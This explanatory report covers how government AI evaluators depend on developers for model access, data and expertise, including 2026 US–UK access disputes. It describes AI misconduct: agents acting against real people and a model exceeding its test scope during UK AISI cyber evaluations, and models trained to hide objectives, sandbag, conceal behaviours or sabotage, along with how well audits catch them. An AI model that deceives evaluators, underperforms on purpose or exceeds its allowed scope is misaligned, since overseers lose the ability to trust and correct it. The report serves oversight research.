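# Government evaluators' dependence on AI developers for access, data and expertise

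## What do government evaluators need from AI developers?

Government evaluators are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or developing biological weapons, and for weak safeguards. The most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly belong to a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies run the models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so an evaluator who wants to test a model before its public release has to ask the company for access. The model alone is seldom enough for a good test. Evaluators may also need a version with the safety filters off, several weeks of testing time, information about how the company built the model, and an engineer to call when the results look strange.

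### The institutions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the British government, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff have studied more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to a model nor any action when the public assessment differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would provide those guarantees. They also record a 17-day gap in the institute's access in autumn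 2026.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assesses foreign adversaries' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign access agreements with NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 with agreements that provide for testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs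 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Classified testing in the United States runs through the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the NSA and several other agencies to set up a secret process for benchmarking the hacking skills of AI models. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then choose to give the government up to 30 days with a model before they pass it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that when the administration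 settled the details of the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately tell Reuters which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers more than it tests models. It oversees the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, with legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code leaves open what "appropriate" means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) aims to fill that gap.

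### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at hacking. The public record covers the start and end of that test well, and the institute's other tests illustrate what happens in between.

The testing began with an offer of access from Anthropic, which announced the model on April 7 and judged it too dangerous for general release. UK AISI was the only body outside the United States that got access to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. At this step, evaluators depend on the developer both for the model and for knowing that it exists. They can do without an offer only when a model is already in circulation. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release on July 16, 2026 and shortly before its weights were due to be published.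 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) gives the results. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. This may partly explain why the individual models named in NIST's list of CAISI's publications for 2025 and 2026 are all Chinese, though assessing adversaries' systems is also one of CAISI's assigned jobs.

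The evaluator and the developer must then agree on which risks the evaluator will test for, which version of the model it will get, for how long, and who may see what. Outsiders rarely learn what they agreed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers share non-public material, they usually do so under one-off contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The executive order for the American scheme sets some conditions, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Agencies must protect confidentiality and intellectual property, guard against insiders, and respect limits on use and disclosure. Because only the developer knows its release schedule, it largely controls how much time evaluators get. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week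 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues note, while some outside assessments run beyond 20 working days.

Then the evaluator connects to the model and adapts its tests to it. The AI Security Institute supplies much of what this step requires itself. It tested Claude Mythos Preview with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and with simulated multi-step attacks. The institute has been making its cyber tests harder since 2023 as models have improved, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

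A government evaluator also has to provide a safe place to run its evaluations. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most work only after it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and rethought the design of the tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. A developer considering whether to hand over an unreleased model has reason to care how well the evaluator can contain it.

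The AI Security Institute depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for versions without the public safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a hacking test however capable it is, and limits on the number of queries can leave too few results for sound statistics. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute ran OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had not deliberately planted any way to break in. Both Astra models solved it. The institute warned that the scores do not describe the models with the public safeguards on. To test those safeguards, it would have needed a different setup from OpenAI.

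Evaluators need to talk with developers after the tests. CEPA reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. Only the developer can fix such vulnerabilities, and its engineers are best placed to tell whether an odd score reflects the model or a fault in the connection.

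The last stage of an evaluation is publishing a report, though this does not always happen. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos within a week. CEPA summarized them as showing that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, while the institute's own headline described continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on longer attack simulations. By contrast, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

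### Four kinds of access

"Access" covers several different things, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a model does badly on hard virology questions. The evaluator wants to know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but something keeps it out of the answers.

An evaluator with *black-box access* can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning that comes before an answer. This is enough to test whether the model still fails at a task when someone rephrases the questions, gives it a search tool, or lets it try a hundred times. A success shows that the model can do the task, but repeated failures do not prove that it cannot, since another phrasing might have worked.

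*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or a selection of its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). This lets the evaluator measure how close the model came to the correct answer. A model that gave the correct answer a 40% probability but wrote a different one was not ignorant of it.

*White-box access* means access to all of a model's internals, including its weights and activations, and the ability to train it further. Evaluators can then ask a tougher question, whether a small amount of extra training would bring out the knowledge. This matters in practice because thieves who stole the weights could do the same training.

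*Outside-the-box access* covers the material around the model: training data, logs, source code, documents and the company's internal test results. An evaluator could use it to check whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data, or whether the developer's own testers got a higher score, and how. Charnock and colleagues call roughly this category "model information" and separate it from their other two categories, access to the model and time. They are right to separate it from model access, since an evaluator may have many documents about a model and still be able to do no more than type questions into it. UK AISI has at least one arrangement that provides some access of this kind, a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data, which the institute lists among its year's achievements. But the partnership covers research topics such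 as monitoring a model's reasoning, and its terms need not extend to the testing of a new product.

Charnock and colleagues combine the categories into three levels and match them to the wording of the EU Code, based on their own interpretation. Black-box access with minimal information corresponds to current "best practice" and might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. Grey-box access with substantial information corresponds to "the state of the art" and suits a release with a significant jump in capability. White-box access with comprehensive information falls under "more innovative" processes, for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. Charnock and colleagues expect these standards to change.

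Companies have reasons, some of them good, for stopping at the lower levels of access. A skilled outsider can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A version without refusals would be useful to a criminal who obtained it. Evaluators who visit several competing companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Hosting them is also inconvenient, because somebody at the company has to set up accounts and supervise the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, nondisclosure agreements and a single liaison officer.

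### Hidden facts and hidden actions

An information asymmetry exists when the developer knows something about its model that the evaluator needs to know but cannot observe. Economists distinguish hidden facts from hidden actions, and their standard examples come from insurance. A person buying health insurance may know of an illness that the insurer cannot see, which is a hidden fact. Someone who stops locking their car after insuring it against theft is taking a hidden action.

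In model testing, the hidden facts include the model's size, its training data, and what it can do when an expert draws out its best work. The hidden actions are what the developer did to the model or with the test results. A company might train a model on questions much like the evaluator's, submit one version for testing and sell another, or run its own test many times and report the most flattering result. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. All of this can happen without bad faith. For example, a team in a hurry can release a late revision without thinking to tell anyone.

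The distinction between hidden facts and hidden actions matters because they need different remedies. Deeper access to the model helps uncover hidden facts, but it helps much less with hidden actions because the evidence for them often lies elsewhere. If a developer tested a model ten times and published one result, an evaluator cannot find this out by questioning the model, and needs the logs or someone willing to talk. Some actions do leave traces in the model itself. For example, a model trained on the test questions may do suspiciously well on their exact wording and worse on a paraphrase.

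No one, including the developers, fully understands these models. According to CEPA, UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and presumably the companies did not know about many of them. Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI, uses the term "verification asymmetry" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for a different problem, which is that AI capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. That gap would remain even if developers were completely candid.

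### What governments know and developers do not

AI developers also depend on governments for expertise. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what helps, and governments keep that knowledge secret for the most dangerous weapons. CEPA cites access to national-security information as one reason the institutes matter to safety testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* makes a similar case for combining government expertise with the company's experience of running AI at scale. Government and industry do hold different knowledge, although a company announcing a partnership can be expected to praise its partner. CAISI's mandate includes working with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods.

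Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, on a classifier, a second AI system that flags conversations with Claude that look like weapons work rather than, say, a student's questions about reactors. Neither could have built it alone, because Anthropic had the model and the agency's specialists knew which questions should cause alarm. But the agency could not hand over its classified files, and Anthropic could not simply pass its users' private conversations to the government. According to Anthropic's August 2025 account, they did the work without sharing either. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that it was free to share, and Anthropic built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial conversations.

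The NSA's benchmarking gives the government a second such advantage. Because the process is classified, a developer has to ask the agencies whether its model counts as a covered model.

Still, government evaluators depend on developers more than developers depend on them. Without a developer's help, evaluators can test only models that are already on the market, whereas a developer can release its model without the government's help, though with weaker safeguards in a few fields where the best knowledge is secret.

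## Who decides what gets tested and what gets published?

No British or US federal law requires developers to give their models to government testers, so a company can refuse. The US government can also block testing or publication. During 2026 it cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models, asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, and stopped its own testing center from publishing assessments.

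### The American agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with NIST in 2024, before CAISI took its present form. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST was to receive each company's major new models both before and after public release. Early access gives the company time to fix what the testers find, and continued access lets the testers check that the company has not released a different model from the one they examined, which it could otherwise do without their knowledge. The agreements covered only two of the frontier companies.

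Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

The public therefore knows that five companies have agreed to testing, but not the terms that would settle a disagreement. It does not know how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether the company must supply a version without safeguards, whether the company may read or change a report before publication, or how much notice either side must give to end the arrangement. Even generous terms would leave CAISI with little power over what happens next because, as Transformer points out, neither the companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to it.

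### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is the basis for the NSA's testing scheme. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. Before answering, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and Pentagon officials. If the answer is yes, the developer may offer the government early access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose together which trusted partners get the model next.

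NIST has a smaller role. The agencies had to consult it, through the Commerce Secretary, when they designed the scheme, but the order does not list it among the bodies that the NSA's director consults about a particular model. Even the Commerce Secretary's role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), in which the lobbying firm BGR compares the order with a rejected draft from May.

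That draft would also have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The final order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered three would still comply. The government could not take it to court, because the order creates no enforceable rights and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for publishing them.

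Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers have secure facilities and are not funded by developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would probably help more with technical errors than with political pressure, since the centers work under contract to the Defense Department, whose own agency runs the benchmark.

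*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a White House official's statement in August that the agencies had finished the framework for voluntary testing by their deadline and that talks on next steps were under way. But the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

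The secrecy makes it hard to answer the questions that the Congressional Research Service raised in July. Its analysts said a voluntary scheme might miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. They also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and internal safety tests. The answers might give the NSA some of the outside-the-box access that evaluators usually lack. Outsiders cannot tell whether developers have agreed to answer such questions because the framework's text is not public.

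### The export controls of June 2026

Later in June the government showed that it could stop a release without a testing law. The Commerce Department imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which cut off their foreign users. The department said it was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

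Export law appealed to officials who wanted to act quickly, because it was already in force. It also changes what "voluntary" means in the testing scheme, because a company deciding whether to show the NSA its next model knows that the same government can take away its foreign customers. OpenAI had a milder experience with GPT-5.6, whose release the administration first delayed and then approved. By July the two companies also needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their restricted models, according to a CNBC report summarized in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

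Export controls are a poor tool for evaluating models. They can keep a model from foreign customers, but they do not give evaluators the training logs, an engineer to explain a strange result, or a copy of the model without safeguards. At most, they give a company a reason to offer these things.

The evaluators did not have the leverage either. Officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI, on what the Anthropic model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the outcome. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people the president listens to, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on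 reopening access. Much of this account rests on reports of private conversations, so each person's exact role is uncertain, but it suggests that a government can have plenty of power over a developer and still make little use of its own testers.

### How the UK lost access

Britain has no such power over American companies. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 later, but it had not received Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released that model to approved partners on September 1. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The FT's sources said the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

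Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The announcement did not explain why UK AISI, which had handled earlier models in the family, had to wait. The EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked access to 5.1, though after months of talks it began testing the older Mythos 5 that month.

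The British government avoided criticizing the company. Jones reports that the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A spokesperson also pointed out that UK AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. On that evidence, the model's absence might have been one company's decision about one product.

Politico then reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.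 The request also affected less specialized products. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names the models that officials wanted to review first as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22.

### The American reasons and the replies

A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A model that is good at finding holes in software will find them for anyone who uses it, so a government may reasonably want to patch its own networks first. Someone might also steal or misuse the model at each new organization that gets access. UK AISI's accident that summer gave some support to this worry. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope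 of the exercise in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice.

The official's other argument is weaker. The official said, "This has been our policy with every new frontier model," and added that the developers were American companies, but UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only three weeks earlier. Either American testers had already finished with that model, or the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

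A rule that puts American testers first also needs to set a deadline, or British tests won't be of much use. By the time Politico reported the request, the September 22 models had launched. Developers can still use findings that arrive after a launch to fix a model, but not to decide whether to release it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the White House request put the weaker team first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such cases because he thought Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He argued that any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent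 testing mandatory. The Next Web collected these reactions before the request became public, when there was still a fairly strong case for treating Mythos 5.1 as a one-off. The request made McBride's prediction look more plausible.

Newton-Rex's remedy would not have solved this problem on its own. A British testing law might bind companies that want to sell in Britain, but in September the companies were also dealing with the US government, which had recently stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would have had to weigh the British market against its standing in Washington.

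### Did testing resume?

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

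The 17-day gap that Cavanaugh and Camilleri record matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Anthropic's most restricted model, Mythos 5.1, which had come out on September 1. Accounts also differ on what the White House did. Butcher describes an order, while Reuters and Politico describe a request. The difference would matter in court, but perhaps not much to a company that had already been through the June export controls.

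The reversal permitted sharing models but did not require it, so it does not by itself show that testing restarted. The evidence that testing did restart is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. UK AISI later published cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model it had tested in early September. It ran those tests with the cyber safeguards off, which required OpenAI's help. Anthropic and the institute published reports side by side on October 23, but these concerned the summer's accident with Mythos 5. The reports show that the two were still working together, but not whether the institute had received anything new.

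### Who controls CAISI's findings?

The October reports also show that UK AISI can publish awkward findings about a company it depends on. It had published its own account of the Mythos 5 accident on August 4, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment. UK AISI had its own reasons to explain the accident, so that account is not the strongest evidence of its freedom to publish. Still, CAISI has recently had less freedom to publish because its own government restricted it.

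In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking about the halt.

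The halt was not complete, at least at first, since NIST published the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after the model's release in July. This may be because the administration minded reports on American models more than reports on foreign ones. But the Kimi assessment is a single case, and British involvement may have made it an exception.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

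In a November 8 Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials said the White House arrangement was informal. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story also reported that Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. It instead issued a statement about Trump's new AI task force, a report he had commissioned on the technology's risks, and continued American leadership. Security could be a reason to publish less, since a detailed report on how a model's safeguards fail would also help people who want to defeat them. But evaluators can omit the dangerous details from a report, and a general halt also withholds findings that would be safe to share.

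Some people see an advantage in the new arrangement, because a testing center close to the president might gain prominence and perhaps money. CAISI's small part in the June decision suggests that it would benefit from more prominence. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. The halt in publication makes that fear hard to check, because outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the government then did.

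### Independence from developers and from governments

An evaluator needs protection from pressure by both companies and the government. A company can influence an evaluation by choosing what to share, or by hinting that it will share less next time. The government of the day can do so by replacing the director, holding back a report or deciding which models the staff may see. Protecting an evaluator from one does not protect it from the other. For example, by the time Congress was asking about the halt in CAISI's reports, OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had publicly urged policymakers to give it more money and support than the administration was providing.

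Some measures make government testers more independent of AI companies but less independent of the officials they work for. When officials can block a company's exports, the company is less able to refuse the government's testers. But the testers then work for officials who have just used that power for political or commercial reasons and may not welcome a finding that complicates the next deal.

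UK AISI is not independent of its government either. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer treats such ties as a strength because they help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them. That seems fair as long as ministers want to hear the findings and let the institute publish them. A minister who opposed this could presumably use some of the White House's methods.

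In the United States, one official holds several of these powers. The National Cyber Director helps manage CAISI, advises the NSA on which models count as covered, and heads the office that asked companies to withhold their models from the British.

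## How much does limited access change what an evaluator can find?

Arguments over access usually assume that testers with more access find more. Researchers can check this by planting a flaw in a model and comparing how well testers with different tools find it, without telling them what it is. In these experiments, more access helps with some tasks but not others. Nearly all of the experiments use small or openly available models. When Charnock and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any company's closed model.

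### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, jointly varied how far into a model an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the network's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), working back from the output. For each combination of resources, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing capacity.

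They scored two of their three tasks by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Internal access mattered least in the fairness task, where the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Except with the smallest probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough of them.

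In the second task, the developer cheated by sometimes returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. A bank, for example, might turn down one loan applicant but show the auditor the approval it gave to a similar one. Auditors who saw only the predictions scored about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model and the largest probe, because a prediction alone doesn't show which input it belongs to. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, which brought the average to only about 0.69. The simulated developer also made no attempt to fake activations, and passed on the true ones for the swapped input. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently would be much harder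 than flipping an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

The third task involved lies told by four open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from a public benchmark in which the models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layer scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, so access to a single layer improved the score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Combining the layer with all 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98.

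Almost all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If this held for frontier models, a company could give evaluators testing for lies most of what they need without handing over its weights. But results varied considerably even among the four models tested. Using only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, which was also the model where adding further layers kept improving the score.

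The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model falsely claiming not to know something after the user had announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not otherwise give, two of the probes did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47), and adding hidden layers made detection slightly worse. The probes had probably learned signs specific to one way of lying, perhaps including traces of the instruction to lie. The 0.67 seems the better guide to what a government evaluator could expect, because nobody can supply labeled examples of the lies that a new model will tell.

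All these numbers should be read with some caution. The fairness and manipulation tasks used toy classifiers with five input features, and the lie-detection task used benchmark data and open-weight models. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 training runs at each point, but a real auditor would not know which run was best. The experiment also did not cover access to training data or permission to train the model further, both of which matter in other work.

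### The search for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a different kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give answers that its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, would score highly, even when those scores favored worse answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model was first trained on fabricated documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

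Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which had only the access an ordinary customer gets, did not.

This game is weak evidence that evaluators need white-box access, though people often cite it as proof. Only one team lacked that access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The winners had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

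Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. The agents needed both interpretability tools, which read a model's internals, and a search engine for the training data. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognizable concepts. It helped only when the researchers had trained it on data that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search the data.

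Their own tool, trained only on generic text, translates activations into ordinary English. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents given this tool but no training data found the root cause in 12% of runs, while agents that could only converse with the model or use a sparse autoencoder almost never did. The 12% is not comparable with the earlier 13% because the two figures come from different agents. Access to a model's internals can therefore reveal something that conversation misses, though not often.

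When the agents could search the pretraining data, where the invented documents were, they did well with the search engine alone, and the new tool added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents limited to the pretraining data. The agents with full access assumed the fault lay in the later stages of training and spent their time looking there.

A searchable copy of the right documents was the most useful thing a developer could have shared for finding this secret. The model's internals are more useful to an evaluator who cannot get the data. But the translating tool starts as a copy of the model under study, so an outsider would need either the weights or a developer willing to build the tool. Most of this work also comes from Anthropic, one of the companies that government evaluators examine.

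### Is black-box access inadequate?

Repeated test failures do not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that has the ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes this argument formally. Anyone who concludes from failed tests alone that a model cannot help build a weapon is assuming that the model did not deliberately underperform.

UK AISI's researchers tested a version of this with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose by imitating a weaker model. A second team had to pick them out from a group that included honest models. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts worked poorly. The second team said it was confident in just one model, which was in fact one of those trained to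 underperform.

The team did somewhat better once it could train the models. The researchers confirmed after the game that training on one correct worked example of a task was enough to restore the full performance of every deliberately weak model. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything, and the team still misjudged most of them. This may matter less than it seems to a safety evaluator, who mainly wants to know what the model can do at its best. Training gives a better estimate of that even if nobody can say why the first score was low.

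The best evidence on the other side is *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to the behavior. An AI agent then investigated each model using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool. With chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs.

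The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. A second AI wrote many varied fragments of text, the model continued them outside its usual chat format, and the agent read the results. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, the same technique gave no improvement over chat, so the gain depended on how well the access was used.

These results are compatible with those of the sandbagging game because the tasks differed. Most of the *AuditBench* models show their behavior somewhere, and the auditor has to think of the right place to look. The sandbagging team had to decide whether a model lacked a skill or was hiding it. Black-box testing is a reasonable way to find problems but a poor way to rule them out, which a government often needs to do when it wants to know whether a model is safe to release.

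Sabotage is also easier to detect if the model isn't concealing it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent caught three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

The label "black-box" can also mislead. The best *AuditBench* tools work by having the model continue raw text or by writing the opening words of its reply. Commercial chat services do not always let customers do either, so evaluators may need the developer's permission to use even these tools.

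### Is deeper access always better?

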